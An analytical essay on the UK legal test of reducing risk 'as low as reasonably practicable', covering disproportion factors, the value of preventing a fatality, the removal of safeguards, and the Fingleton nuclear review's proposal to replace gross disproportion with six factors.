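The top region is only partly a legal prohibition. Two of the nine BSLs are legal limits on radiation dose, 20 mSv for workers and 1 mSv for the public, and cost cannot excuse a breach of either. The other seven are policy. ONR's guide to ALARP calls fixed legal limits of this kind prescriptive duties, in contrast to goal-based duties, which require whatever is reasonable.

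ONR expects a new facility to meet the BSLs, but an existing one may exceed them because it was built to earlier standards or has deteriorated. Its operator can continue above a BSL if it shows that nothing more is reasonably practicable in the short term and has a clear plan to reduce the risk as soon as is reasonably practicable. Otherwise ONR will consider shutting the facility down or restricting what it does. Reasonable practicability thus determines whether the plant stays open and how quickly it must improve, even though the top region was supposed to override it.

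Temporary risks get similar treatment. A team that dismantles an old reactor may have to break into its containment, which raises the risk for a while to end it permanently. ONR accepts that the risk from such work can exceed the annual levels, scaled to the period of the work, provided the operator assesses and justifies it. The operator cannot rely on short duration alone, and inspectors should be wary if it keeps extending the period because the work is unfinished.

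These exceptions are defensible because closing an old nuclear plant does not remove the radioactive material inside it, and banning dangerous repairs could leave people exposed to a worse hazard for longer. But an operator could also use them to keep running without spending money on improvements, so the deadline in the improvement plan is important.

HSE and Fingleton explain the intolerable region differently. Under HSE's chemical-site guidance, a duty-holder in this region has by definition failed to show that its risk is ALARP. Fingleton describes risks that society considers intolerable "even if ALARP". His account fits the law better. An operator might have taken every measure whose cost is not grossly disproportionate and still expose workers to a 1 in 500 annual risk of death. That operator would have satisfied Asquith's test, so a regulator that wanted to stop it would have to rely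 on a separate judgment that some risks are too high to run.

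## Gross disproportion as a number

Regulators sometimes write Asquith's test as a fraction. Slides shown to British pipeline operators at a meeting of their association, UKOPA (2006), put it in roughly this form. A duty-holder may refuse a measure only if:

sacrifice ÷ value of the risk reduction > disproportion factor

This is the tilted rule with both sides divided by *H*, the harm that the measure would prevent. HSE drafted instructions for the calculation, now available as UKOPA's *Cost Benefit Analysis (CBA) Checklist* (2004). HSE does not expect a detailed calculation for most decisions, and a calculation cannot show by itself that a risk is ALARP. But it does show how much a company would have to spend under a given reading of "gross".

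### Valuing a reduction in risk

The bottom of the fraction is an expected harm, expressed in money. For deaths, the formula is:

Δp × N × V × T

Δp is the fall in the yearly probability of the accident, N is the number of people it would kill, V is the value of preventing one death, and T is the number of years the measure would last. The duty-holder adds similar terms for injuries, illness and, where relevant, environmental damage, and can also include the avoided cost of emergency services, evacuation and decontamination.

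V is called the value of preventing a fatality (VPF). The mine and factory examples above use a rounded value of £2 million. *Assessing the costs and benefits of health and safety interventions in rail* (2025), a review by the Office of Rail and Road (ORR), the railway safety regulator, gives the official figure for 2024 as £2,467,000. RSSB, the rail industry's standards body, has since updated the figure, as it announced in its *Risk and Safety Intelligence Updates*.

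The VPF largely reflects what people say they would pay to lower a small risk of death. Suppose 100,000 people would each pay £24.67 to cut their own risk by 1 in 100,000. Together they would pay £2,467,000, and on average one fewer of them would die. The VPF is therefore not the price of a particular person's life, and the people at risk do not receive the money.

Costs and benefits count for less the later they arrive. HSE discounts costs at 3.5% a year but health and safety benefits at 1.5%, because it assumes that the value people place on safety rises by about 2% a year as they get richer. A £1,000 safety benefit 25 years from now is worth about £690 today, while a £1,000 cost at the same date is worth about £420. Discounting can therefore change the result of a close case in favor of a measure whose costs come late, and HSE's draft requires a duty-holder to check for this before rejecting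 such a measure. HSE's *Cost-benefits detailed analysis* of possible changes to accident reporting uses the same two rates over a ten-year period.

In its draft, HSE advised caution about any refusal that depends on looking more than 50 years ahead. Over long periods, nuclear operators could use discounting to make delay look cheap, since dismantling a plant in 40 years costs less in today's money than dismantling it now. ONR, the nuclear regulator, says in its guide for inspectors, *Regulating duties to reduce risks to ALARP*, that it typically rejects this argument if the operator has no other.

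### What counts as sacrifice

The numerator includes the cost of installing, operating and maintaining the measure, and of training people to use it. It also includes business lost in a shutdown, if the company shuts down only to fit the measure. If the plant was going to close for maintenance anyway, only the extra days count. When a repair interrupts oil production, the main cost is interest on the delayed income, because the company can pump the oil later.

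A duty-holder can count only its own costs, and must leave out expensive extras that the measure doesn't need to work. It must also subtract any savings from the measure, such as lower running costs or avoided damage to the plant.

Whether a company subtracts a saving from the cost or adds it to the benefit can change the decision. Suppose a measure costs £850,000, prevents £200,000 of expected harm and saves £100,000 in repairs, and the disproportion factor is 3. If the company subtracts the saving from the cost, the ratio is £750,000 ÷ £200,000, or 3.75, and it may refuse the measure. If it adds the saving to the benefit, the ratio is £850,000 ÷ £300,000, or about 2.8, and it must go ahead. HSE noted that some duty-holders use the second method, which favors safety because the factor then multiplies the savings too.

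HSE does not require companies to count damage an accident would do to their reputation, share price or market share. Industry commenters on the draft pointed out that these losses can dominate a calculation (UKOPA, 2025). ORR found that rail companies often seemed to make safety decisions to protect their reputations. A company's safety spending is therefore poor evidence of the disproportion factor it thinks the law requires.

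### HSE's chemical plant explosion

HSE's draft ends with a historical worked example that uses money values from 2003. HSE is now republishing the wider risk policy it belongs to. In the example, a chemical plant that will run for 25 years has a 1 in 100,000 chance each year of an explosion that would kill 20 people and injure 240. HSE asks how much the company could reasonably spend to eliminate the risk.

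| Harm | People | Value per person | Expected harm over 25 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deaths | 20 | £1,250,000 | £6,250 |
| Major injuries | 40 | £140,000 | £1,400 |
| Minor injuries | 200 | £11,000 | £550 |
| Total | 260 | | £8,200 |

Because the explosion would be severe, HSE allowed for a high disproportion factor, but thought a factor of more than 10 was unlikely. It concluded that spending up to about £82,000 might be reasonably practicable. A company that used a smaller factor would have to justify it.

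That is a small sum for preventing 20 deaths because the chance of an explosion over the plant's whole life is only 1 in 4,000. If all three values had risen in line with the VPF, the limit would now be about £162,000. HSE left out discounting, which would lower the original limit to about £68,000. The industry comments noted that it also left out clean-up costs, which would raise the limit.

The probability matters more than any of these adjustments. In its withdrawn guidance on hazardous installations, HSE warned that estimates of accident frequency can be wrong by a factor of ten or more. If the true chance of the explosion were 1 in 10,000 a year, the £82,000 limit would rise to £820,000.

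HSE's draft therefore asked duty-holders to test how much the result depends on their assumptions. If an input could be wrong by a factor of 3, a ratio less than 3 times the disproportion factor is not a compelling reason to refuse a measure, unless the company has already used the most cautious value for that input. At this plant, a £200,000 measure has a ratio of about 24, which is 2.4 times the disproportion factor of 10, so a company that had used middling estimates would struggle to justify refusing it.

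HSE says that spending £1 million to prevent an explosion that could kill 150 people is plainly not grossly disproportionate. That is obvious only if the explosion is a good deal more likely than the one in the example. If it were equally unlikely, the same arithmetic would give an expected harm from deaths of about £47,000, and the cost would be about 21 times that. With the 2024 VPF, the cost would still be nearly 11 times the expected harm.

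### Where the factors came from

HSE says that the courts have given no authoritative guidance on what to consider when deciding whether a disproportion is gross. The figures that regulators quote come from the Sizewell B inquiry, where, according to ONR, John Locke, a former director general of HSE, suggested them. HSE and ONR repeat his numbers without giving any calculation behind them. Other figures have appeared since:

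| Where the figure appears | Suggested factor |
|---|---|
| Locke's evidence to the Sizewell B inquiry | Up to 3 for workers; about 2 for low risks to the public and about 10 for high ones |
| HSE's draft checklist, 2004 | Upwards of 1; more than 10 unlikely in the explosion example |
| Slides for pipeline operators, 2006 | Rarely more than about 30 |
| HSE's withdrawn guidance on hazardous installations | At least 1, possibly 2, near the broadly acceptable region; at least 10 at the intolerable boundary |
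| Transport for London and ScotRail, reported in 2025 | About 3 |

The two boundaries in HSE's withdrawn guidance correspond to the Basic Safety Objective and the Basic Safety Level on a nuclear site. *The economic impact of ONR safety regulation* (Radov, Spackman and Koenig, 2016) describes a similar scale in the nuclear regulator's guidance, where factors range from 2 to 10 and the higher ones apply to activities close to a limit such as a Basic Safety Level. Radov, Spackman and Koenig are economists at the consultancy NERA, and ONR commissioned their report.

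The meaning of 10 differs between these sources. For Locke it was a typical value for high risks to the public, in the explosion example it was a probable maximum, and in the guidance on hazardous installations it was a minimum. A company near the upper boundary could therefore find support for either adopting or rejecting a measure with a ratio of 15.

HSE instructed that the factor should rise with the risk but left the intermediate values to professional judgment. Suppose the factor for workers rises from 1 at an annual risk of 1 in 1,000,000 to 10 at 1 in 1,000. At a risk of 1 in 10,000, the factor would be about 1.9 if it rose linearly with the risk, but 7 if it rose by an equal amount each time the risk grew tenfold.

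Few duty-holders seem to use a number. ORR found that most rail companies test whether a measure is reasonably practicable, but that few have a standard ratio. ScotRail used a ratio of about 3 to assess recommendations made after the Carmont derailment. *Costs and Benefits of Safety Interventions* (2025), by the engineering consultancy Arup, reports that cost-benefit analysis is rare at Network Rail, which runs most of Britain's track, except at level crossings, where staff routinely use disproportion factors. In their nuclear interviews, Radov and colleagues came across only one use of a factor, which was 10, apparently because the hazard was large.

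### From cost-benefit analysis to a ban

With a factor of 1, the inequality becomes the break-even rule of ordinary cost-benefit analysis, but the results can still differ. If a lower speed limit made a railway safer but delayed its passengers, an ordinary analysis would include the passengers' lost time. Under HSE's draft, the train company could count only its own losses. Leaving out the passengers' time favors safety even with a factor of 1.

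As the factor grows without limit, cost can no longer justify rejecting a measure, so the duty-holder must take every measure that is physically possible, as under the no-regression rule. If stopping the activity counts as a measure, the rule becomes a ban on any activity that carries risk.

In the intolerable region, the factor is effectively infinite, because HSE does not accept a cost-benefit analysis as a justification for a risk that high. The factor therefore jumps at the boundary. If it is 10 just below the boundary, an employer there can refuse a measure that costs 15 times its benefit, while an employer just above the boundary cannot. Radov and colleagues think it reasonable to raise the factor near the limit instead of having a sudden change at one level of risk, but this makes the jump smaller without removing it.

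### Reasons for a factor above 1

The usual economic case for safety regulation is that a company does not bear the full cost of the deaths it causes. That supports a factor of 1. Counting every death at the full VPF already makes the company treat its neighbors' losses as its own, so a higher factor needs a further reason.

Uncertainty about the risk is one possible reason for a disproportion factor. Suppose engineers think the annual chance of an explosion is equally likely to be 1 in 1,000,000, 1 in 100,000 or 1 in 10,000. The middle estimate is 1 in 100,000, but the average is 3.7 in 100,000 because the worst possibility outweighs the other two. A company that used the middle estimate would undervalue the safety measure, and a factor of 3.7 would exactly correct the error, but no correction would be needed if the company used the average. HSE asked for cautious estimates and a sensitivity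 test as well as the factor, so a careful company could allow for the same uncertainty three times.

The factor can also stand in for harms that the calculation leaves out. Radov and colleagues give the example of a major accident's effects on the nuclear industry and on energy policy, which an official model of accident costs did not cover. They accept that regulators should allow for such harms, but warn that a multiplier can look arbitrary. A multiplier also adds little when the calculated harm is small. An accident that injured almost nobody but led a country to close its reactors would still have a small expected harm in the calculation after multiplying by ten. An explicit estimate of the omitted harm, or even a written judgment, would handle this case better.

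ORR supports a higher factor for accidents that could kill many people at once, such as a derailment or a bridge collapse. The basic formula gives 20 deaths in one explosion the same weight as 20 deaths in separate falls. However, a large accident is worse partly because of the evacuation, emergency response and clean-up. If a duty-holder has already counted avoiding these as a benefit, raising the factor for the same reason would count them twice.

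The remaining justification for a higher factor is the view that deaths in one event are worse than the same number of deaths in separate events. At the 2024 VPF, a factor of 2 requires a company to spend up to £4.9 million for each death it would prevent, and a factor of 10 requires up to £24.7 million. A person killed alone loses as much as one killed in a disaster, so this fivefold difference has to be justified by effects on other people, such as lost trust in an industry.

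Dread creates a similar problem. HSE's draft doubled the VPF for deaths from cancer, presumably because people fear cancer more than a sudden accident. A nuclear operator that used the doubled value and also chose a high disproportion factor because people fear radiation would count much of that fear twice.

Fairness is a better argument for a factor above 1. People who live near a plant may get nothing from it except the risk, and cost-benefit analysis adds up gains and losses regardless of who gets them. A factor above 1 makes it harder for a company to save money by leaving its neighbors in danger. Nothing else in the formula does this, but the regions of risk partly do. The intolerable region begins at a risk ten times lower for the public than for workers, so a factor that rises toward the boundary already rises sooner for the public. Locke's figures don't follow the fairness principle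 consistently. He suggested about 2 for low risks to the public but up to 3 for workers, even though workers are paid.

The duty-holder also calculates the costs and harms itself, and it saves money if it overstates the cost of a measure or understates the harm. Much of HSE's draft consists of ways to catch both. A factor above 1 gives some protection when an inspector can't check every input. This differs from a margin for honest uncertainty because a company's errors will tend to favor the company. But this argument supports a factor that depends on how well outsiders can check the figures, rather than one that depends mainly on the level of risk.

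Fairness and the duty-holder's self-interest are therefore the two best reasons for a factor above 1. Neither explains why it should be 10.

### Other uses of the money

Economists object that a high factor directs money to measures that provide less safety per pound than others could. With a factor of 10, a company may have to spend £24.7 million to prevent one death. If other measures could prevent a death for the VPF, the same money would prevent ten. Radov and colleagues argue that even a factor of 2 would not be good practice in other public services when the risks are well known and extremely low, especially if public money could save lives elsewhere. The British government's appraisal guidance, *Managing risks to the public*, also favors consistent values for preventing deaths, and less spending where the benefits do not justify the cost.

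How strong this objection is depends on who pays for the safety measure. The government supplied £12.5 billion of the operational railway's income in 2023–24, just under half the total, and it pays to dismantle many old nuclear sites. Money saved in these areas could plausibly go to hospitals. A private chemical company that refuses a safety measure has no obligation to spend the savings on anyone's health and may pay them to shareholders, in which case the savings may not prevent any deaths.

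The law gives a company little room to reject a safety measure because it would rather spend the money on a more effective one at another of its plants. As ORR explains, a duty-holder cannot offset one risk against another, and has to reduce each as far as is reasonably practicable. If the better measure at the other plant is reasonably practicable, the company already has to take it. The rule stops the company from leaving people at the first plant at greater risk in order to protect more people elsewhere, but it can also mean that its safety spending saves fewer lives in total.

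Radov and colleagues also point out that Asquith wrote when courts put a far lower value on a death. They cite a calculation that, after adjusting for inflation, the official VPF in 2009 was about 60 times the compensation paid to Edwards's widow. They suggest that spending in proportion to today's values would therefore amply satisfy a test of gross disproportion based on 1949 values. This is not very convincing, because compensation after a death is a different quantity from what people would pay to prevent one, and the court in Edwards never put a value on the risk. The same ratio can also still apply when values change, so if society now puts a higher value on preventing a death, the sacrifice that counts as grossly disproportionate rises too.

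They disagree with regulators less in practice than this suggests. They accept that a factor of 2 may be appropriate when the hazards are uncertain, although they doubt anyone would call it "gross". They would ask companies for spending proportionate to all the relevant benefits to society, with an explicit margin of safety where needed, and they expect the results to be very similar in most cases. The main change would be that a regulator who wanted a company to spend ten times the measured benefit would have to explain which harms or doubts accounted for the difference.

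## Good practice as the baseline, and arguments for removing a safeguard

Most ALARP decisions involve no calculation. HSE tells its new staff that in "the great majority of cases" they can compare what a duty-holder does with relevant good practice. Formal techniques such as cost-benefit analysis are for high hazards and complex or novel situations, and even then they build on good practice.

### What counts as good practice

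HSE reserves the term for ways of controlling a risk that it has recognized as enough to satisfy the law in the circumstances they were meant for. HSE's *Assessing compliance with the law in individual cases* (2003) distinguishes this from "best practice", which usually goes beyond the legal minimum. ONR ranks the sources by the weight they would probably carry in court:

- Approved Codes of Practice
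- other guidance that a regulator has published
- other written sources, such as British and international standards or guidance from industry bodies
- unwritten practice that is well established in an industry

An employer that follows one of the codes has done enough to comply with the law on the matters that code covers. If prosecutors prove that an employer departed from a code, the court will find the employer at fault unless the employer can show that it complied with the law in some other way.

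Before HSE recognizes a practice, it checks that the practice weighs the risk, the sacrifice and the benefits. A duty-holder with a typical case can therefore rely on that weighing and skip the computation. HSE also prefers practices that remove a hazard or control it at the source to those that rely on procedures or protective equipment. For the loud machine in the workshop, a quieter machine would rank above ear defenders.

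In *Experiences in ALARP Demonstration*, Rushton and Finch (2018) draw on their work as consultants to chemical sites and other hazardous plants. They write that a duty-holder's case can consist of just two claims: that good practice covers the whole activity, and that the duty-holder is following it. A duty-holder that wants to do something different must satisfy HSE that its own measures control the risk at least as well.

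### When good practice is not enough

In the longest form of the case, the duty holder also identifies what good practice does not cover, lists further measures, and either adopts each one or justifies leaving it out. HSE expects this where an accident could harm many people at once and good practice does not fully cover the circumstances.

One reason is that a large site can combine hazards that were not foreseen when a code was written. HSE's withdrawn guidance on hazardous installations also warned that most guidance for onshore industries did not deal adequately with risks to the public. An operator could follow every code written to protect workers and still have given little thought to the neighbors. When the possible consequences are severe, HSE gives more weight to sound engineering than to arguments that a failure is improbable. This is sensible because estimates of accident frequency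 are so uncertain.

A new technology may have no good practice of its own. The duty-holder then follows whatever existing practice applies and, for the rest, compares risk with sacrifice from first principles. This takes more work than a conventional design would, so relying on good practice tends to favor established technology even when the new one is safer.

Good practice has changed since old plants were built, so HSE expects their operators to compare existing measures with current standards and upgrade them where reasonably practicable, even if only partially. ONR may accept that an upgrade is not worthwhile for a nuclear facility that will soon close, but only if the closing date is irrevocably fixed, typically within ten years.

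### What HSE says about removing a safeguard

Reverse ALARP is the argument that a duty-holder may remove an existing safeguard because the saving outweighs the added risk. It is the part of the doctrine closest to a model update that behaves worse than the previous version. OGUK's *Guidelines on Risk Related Decision Making Issue 2* (2022), written for the offshore oil and gas industry, has a section on avoiding this argument.

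HSE's clearest statement is in its withdrawn guidance for inspectors of hazardous installations, where it told them that relaxing a control measure "will be exceptional". It gave two examples, both in which the danger has shrunk: new evidence that a substance is far less toxic than people had thought, and a significant fall in the number of people at risk. In the same guidance, HSE ruled out accepting an option that protects people less but is significantly cheaper, because the law requires risks to be as low as is reasonably practicable.

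HSE's current guidance is consistent with this but less absolute. HSE does not normally accept less protection than current good practice provides, and a duty-holder cannot use cost-benefit analysis to undermine existing standards. But HSE accepts a relaxation if sound evidence shows that a hazard is significantly less risky than people believed, provided the new arrangements are still ALARP. It also lets a company that voluntarily went beyond good practice drop back to a standard that HSE accepts as ALARP.

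### One safeguard, two decisions

In a hypothetical chemical plant, a gas leak could kill ten workers. A detector that automatically shuts a valve would cut the chance of such a leak from 1 in 10,000 a year to 1 in 40,000. At £2 million per death prevented, this reduction is worth £1,500 a year. The system costs £60,000 to install and £3,000 a year to run, and it lasts 20 years. In this example, good practice for this kind of plant does not include the system, the disproportion factor is 3, and there is no discounting.

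| Decision | Cost over 20 years | Harm prevented | Ratio | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Whether to install the system | £120,000 | £30,000 | 4 | Company may decline |
| Whether to keep it, just after installation | £60,000 | £30,000 | 2 | Company must keep it |

The company may decline to install the detector, but once it has installed one, it can't remove it, even though nothing about the workers or the leak has changed. The company can't recover the £60,000 it spent on installation, so the only sacrifice left to weigh is the running cost. HSE's instruction to start the computation from "the current situation" when reviewing an existing plant leads to the same result.

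A manager making the reverse ALARP argument could correctly say that removing the detector saves £60,000 and adds only £30,000 of expected harm. That would justify removal under ordinary cost-benefit analysis, but not under ALARP. The company must show gross disproportion to remove a safeguard, just as it must to refuse one, and keeping the detector costs only twice the value of the harm it prevents.

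The same test can also permit removal. If the running cost doubled to £6,000 a year, the ratio for keeping the detector would rise to 4. The Office of the National Rail Safety Regulator (ONRSR), which regulates Australian railways under a statute that expressly mentions grossly disproportionate cost, lists a substantial increase in the cost of maintaining a control as one of four situations that may justify removing it (*Meaning of duty to ensure safety so far as is reasonably practicable*, 2021). ONRSR adds that the operator may then have to introduce a different control instead of accepting the extra risk.

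### Whether the asymmetry is justified

Much of the difference between refusing a safeguard and removing it therefore comes from money already spent. That is a good reason to treat the two decisions differently, but it applies only until the detector wears out. After 20 years the company has to decide whether to buy another for £60,000, and the ratio is 4 again. A regulator that insisted on a replacement would need some other reason, since it would not require the detector at an identical plant that never had one.

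Arguments for removing a safeguard may need extra scrutiny for several reasons. A safeguard that works can look unnecessary, because a plant with a detector and no deaths has no record of what would happen without the detector. If a company drops five safeguards one after another and each removal raises the risk by 10%, the total risk rises by 61%, though no single step looked serious. The company that does the calculation also keeps the savings, so it has an incentive to favor removal.

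These are reasons to demand better evidence for a removal and to compare the plant with its original state as well as its current one, but not to ban removals permanently. If the evidence is good and the cumulative risk is still ALARP, requiring a replacement at one plant but not at its twin only favors the status quo. Workers at the first plant may have come to rely on the detector, but this mostly supports consulting them and giving them notice.

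The hardest case is a safeguard that was excessive from the start. ONRSR accepts that an operator may be able to remove a control if it can show that the control was not necessary "in the first place". HSE's permission to drop a self-imposed higher standard supports the same conclusion. Our detector was excessive in this sense, since the company could lawfully have refused to install it. Yet if we calculate from the current situation, the company must keep it.

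ONRSR's list of unacceptable removals suggests that an operator that proves a safeguard was excessive may run the test again, but that the proof does not settle the result. An operator may not remove a control if the remaining risk would no longer be as low as is reasonably practicable, or remove one to cut operating costs without considering whether it is reasonably practicable. It must also carry out a comprehensive risk assessment before the removal. If the detector cost £12,000 a year to run, eight times its benefit, the company could remove it under the ordinary test, without any special rule.

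This answer gives companies a reason not to try voluntary safeguards, particularly ones they aren't sure will work, because they would expect to have to keep them. HSE's more permissive rule avoids discouraging such experiments, but it sometimes lets a company remove protection that had become cheap to keep.

### The complaint that standards only rise

Industry complains of the opposite of reverse ALARP, which is that good practice only gets stricter. One company adopts a stricter measure, others copy it, and a regulator recognizes it as good practice. After that, ONR's inspectors should not accept a cost-benefit analysis as a reason to reject the measure unless the alternative is demonstrably equivalent or better. Each step is defensible, but nobody may have asked whether the measure's cost was grossly disproportionate.

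Fingleton's *Nuclear Regulatory Review 2025* makes this argument about radiation, citing dose targets that were cut in 2006 after doses in the industry had fallen. Operators that voluntarily reduced doses had in effect tightened the target for everyone. According to the trade publication NEI Magazine, the resulting targets are stricter than safety requires in normal operation and push operators to eliminate risk instead of finding the best overall level of protection. The targets matter here because ONR treats the principles that contain them as good practice.

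The Review was meant to speed up the approval of reactors (World Nuclear News, *UK nuclear regulators set out plans to implement reforms*, 2026), so it had reason to look for excess. The 2006 example is still strong, because ONR itself acknowledged that new risk estimates had not prompted the change.

HSE says it is a fallacy that ALARP means continually raising standards. A better technique becomes compulsory only if its cost is not grossly disproportionate, and inspectors should not enforce a high standard just because a few employers have adopted it. This is a good answer to the crudest complaint about rising standards, but a weaker one once most of an industry has adopted the measure, because well-established practice is a source of good practice. If a whole industry spends on safety to protect its reputation, as rail companies often seem to, its normal practice may exceed what the law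 would have required. HSE is supposed to check that the sacrifice is justified before it recognizes something as good practice, so whether standards keep rising this way depends on how carefully it checks.

The duty itself requires some of the rise in standards, as when a safeguard becomes cheaper or a hazard turns out to be worse than people thought. HSE's withdrawn chemical-site guidance treated good practice as subject to continuous improvement for this kind of reason. The complaint about rising standards is persuasive only where they rise without any such change.

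ONR already limits the ratchet when a company builds several reactors to the same design. It may let the last completed plant serve as the template for the next without reopening the earlier ALARP arguments. The overall risk must be low, the interval between plants must be reasonable, and the company must still learn from experience.

### ONR's 2026 policy on good practice

ONR's *Government, regulators and industry unite on new efficient regulatory principles* (February 2026) announced a new team to correct misunderstandings about relevant good practice through workshops for inspectors and industry. ONR was also promoting good practice as a way to avoid unnecessary analysis from first principles. Nuclear companies benefit from that shortcut, so they object mainly to good practice being treated as a rule.

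On September 30, ONR published a policy, *Using relevant good practice in regulatory judgement*, in response to the Review. The announcement, reprinted alongside Wangmo's (2026) article *Government ‘slow walking’ on delivering nuclear regulatory overhaul*, describes good practice as a regulatory concept that is not prescribed in law. Inspectors may draw on sources ranging from approved codes to international practice and other industries, and ONR says the policy does not lower safety standards. Wangmo's article cites a Centre for British Progress assessment that only 10 of the Review's 47 recommendations had made significant headway.

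ONR's October 2025 guide for inspectors had already stated that good practice "has no legal basis" and that duty-holders may choose another approach if they still reduce the risk as far as the law requires. Approved codes are an exception, because the 1974 Act gives them legal force. Drawing on more sources could help an operator justify an unusual design, but it could equally give an inspector more practices to ask for.

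A duty-holder also has a strong incentive to treat good practice as binding, whatever ONR calls it. Section 40 puts the burden of proof on the duty-holder, and the regulator's view of good practice is likely to persuade a court. Following the standard is therefore usually legally safer, even for a duty-holder that thinks it excessive. The policy will make safeguards easier to remove only if inspectors become willing to accept well-argued departures from good practice.

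## Whether the test is too vague

An inspector who judges a departure from good practice has to apply a phrase that Parliament never defined. Some critics say that a company therefore can't know in advance whether it complies. Others say that this uncertainty leads companies to spend far too much on safety, and a third group worries that a loose standard lets companies do too little. These complaints need separate answers, because a more lenient test might reduce overspending but would also make it easier to leave people unprotected.

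### Knowing in advance what complies

Unpredictability is a serious fault in a criminal law. A company that misjudges what is reasonably practicable commits an offence, and it has to prove its defence. Fingleton found that regulators too often tell a company that its proposal is not good enough without saying what would be good enough, because they see working that out as the company's job.

His best example is Hitachi-GE's Advanced Boiling Water Reactor, which went through the Generic Design Assessment, British regulators' review of a reactor design before construction. The design put the spent fuel pool on the operating deck, as is standard in boiling water reactors, and the company argued from international experience that the risk was ALARP. Some ONR inspectors disagreed, citing a 30-centimeter lift limit at Sizewell B as good practice, although Sizewell B has a fundamentally different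 design. They raised alternatives including dual lifting systems, ramps and major changes to the building. One ramp would have been 230 meters long and would in effect have required redesigning the whole site. ONR eventually accepted the original design, but the challenge had already taken significant time and money.

I think this is better evidence of unpredictability than of excessive caution, which is how Fingleton presents it. Nobody built the ramp, and the company's first answer was acceptable, but the company could only find that out through a long argument.

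Most duty-holders never have such an argument, because they can follow an approved code or other recognized good practice. Companies with unusual designs have other ways to find out what the test requires of them. Under the UK government's *Ways of working principles to guide the application of ALARP and BAT*, companies should be able to seek clarification or a second opinion. (BAT, or best available techniques, is a similar standard in environmental regulation.) Paul Fyfe of ONR told the House of Commons Energy Security and Net Zero Committee's inquiry *Revisiting the nuclear roadmap* (2026) that an internal team would openly challenge the inspectors who make decisions. These arrangements may bring an answer sooner, but a designer still can't work it out alone.

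A precise definition of "gross" would help less than one might expect, because companies are often more uncertain about the size of the risk than about what the word means. Suppose Parliament fixed the disproportion factor at 5. A measure costs £4 million, and the company's engineers can only estimate that the risk reduction is worth between £200,000 and £2 million. HSE has warned that estimates of accident frequency can be wrong by that much. The ratio of cost to benefit is then between 2 and 20, so the company still doesn't know whether it may refuse the measure. A fixed factor would be more useful for radiation doses in normal operation, which operators can estimate much better than the chance of a rare accident.

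### Why companies add safeguards the law doesn't require

Fingleton's main criticism is that the test has produced a culture of excessive caution. He argues that the system punishes failure but cannot reward success, and that companies often add a safeguard because they expect it to be easier than arguing with the regulator.

Giving in can be sensible for the company even when the law is on its side. Suppose a safeguard costs £2 million and prevents £50,000 of expected harm. The cost is 40 times the benefit, a higher ratio than any disproportion factor that regulators have suggested. But if proving this would delay a project by two months, at a cost of £3 million a month, the company saves £4 million by adopting the safeguard. A different legal test would change the company's decision only if it shortened the argument.

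During the assessment of the same Hitachi-GE design, its designers added high-efficiency filters to the ventilation exhausts of the radioactive waste building and the fuel handling area. Fingleton calls the change expensive and puts its benefit at one ten-thousandth of the legal dose limit.

If he means the public limit of 1 mSv, the filters reduced the dose by 0.0001 mSv a year. On the linear model, that lowers a person's risk of death by 1 in 200 million. If a million people each received the full benefit, the filters would prevent 0.005 deaths a year. At the 2024 value of preventing a fatality, that is worth about £12,000 a year, or roughly £740,000 over 60 years without discounting. Even with a disproportion factor of 10, the company would have to spend at most £7.4 million. The true figure would be far lower, because few people live close enough to a plant to receive the highest dose.

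The existing test would therefore have excused the company from fitting filters that cost much more than that. Fingleton reports that in practice the factor is 10 for a plant at the Basic Safety Level but only 1 at the Basic Safety Objective, so deleting "gross" would have changed nothing if this plant's emissions were already near the Objective. He also describes the alternatives to the fuel pool, including the ramp, as "grossly disproportionate", so the company could lawfully have refused them under the test he wants to replace.

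Fingleton's one success story leads to the same conclusion. The Atomic Weapons Establishment, which builds Britain's nuclear warheads, saved about £94 million in capital costs and nine months on a program of work by pushing for proportionate treatment of the earthquake protections on a new facility. The regulator accepted its case under the present law. The savings support Fingleton's claim that caution is expensive, but not the claim that the legal test makes that caution unavoidable. Still, an established operator can withstand such a dispute more easily than a newcomer. Fingleton found that some new entrants feared pushing back would damage their reputation with regulators.

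The Office for Nuclear Regulation (ONR) accepts part of this diagnosis. Its *Response to the Nuclear Task Force Interim Report* (2025) acknowledges that duty-holders seldom challenge ONR's decisions, although ONR publishes procedures for doing so. It also cites a review of ONR's culture, which ONR commissioned from Alliance Manchester Business School in 2023, that found a tendency towards perfectionism and risk aversion. Fyfe told the committee that staff had sometimes looked for perfection when less would have been enough.

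Lizzi Collinge, an MP whose constituency contains the Heysham reactors, was harsher, calling ONR "risk-averse to the point of silliness" for requiring old reactors to withstand an earthquake expected once in 10,000 years. Fyfe answered that ONR follows international good practice. The safety profession is also divided over ONR's approach. An article in the British Safety Council's *A new path for nuclear* describes a sector that pursues zero risk and pushes ALARP to its limit because people see the consequences of a nuclear failure as so severe.

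Vagueness can't be the whole explanation, since the same statutory words apply to workshops, railways and chemical plants, where companies often do without elaborate calculations. Other features of the nuclear industry also encourage caution. A reactor developer needs the regulator's approval before it can build, so it loses money for every month of disagreement. Fingleton also blames the near-monopoly in much of the industry, which gives companies little financial reason to cut costs or challenge a regulator. Mustafa Latif-Aramesh, a lawyer who served on his taskforce, told MPs that the taskforce had identified "a systems problem" and was not accusing the regulators in particular.

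The size of the problem is also hard to judge from this evidence. Fingleton did not give references for his case studies, partly so that people would speak openly. Without a price for the filters, outsiders can't calculate how disproportionate they were. A few cases chosen by a review with a brief to speed up construction can show that excessive caution happens, but not how common it is.

### Six factors in place of gross disproportion

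Fingleton's remedy, Recommendation 8, is to change the law. Ministers would make secondary legislation under the 1974 Act, and the question would no longer be whether a measure is grossly disproportionate, but what is proportionate to the risk. Six factors would settle that:

- the nature of the hazard
- how likely it is to occur
- how much harm it could do, and how many people it might foreseeably affect
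- the cost, time and difficulty of the measure
- any relevant policy guidance from the Secretary of State or the regulator
- whether the measure might prevent a desirable activity, completely or in part

Besides the cost of caution, his reasons are that the case law is inconsistent, as Lord Mance's objection to a "gloss" on the statute shows, and that other countries do not use the concept of gross disproportion.

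Four of the factors restate what a duty-holder already does, which is weigh the danger against the money, time and trouble of reducing it. The reference to policy guidance could make the law more predictable if ministers wrote specific guidance. The reference to a desirable activity is the main addition, because under HSE's rules a duty-holder counts only its own costs. An electricity company can't refuse a safeguard on the grounds that the delay would mean burning more gas, even though Fingleton estimates that one reactor at Hinkley Point C could prevent 4.8 million tonnes of carbon emissions a year.

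He has a point that someone should count those emissions. But they are so large that they could outweigh almost any safeguard that delayed a reactor, and workers and neighbors would lose the protection. Under R2P2, such wider questions go to the government rather than HSE, and Fingleton wants ministers to consider them when they decide which risks are tolerable. If ministers have already done so, letting each company cite the same benefit when it refuses a measure would count that benefit twice.

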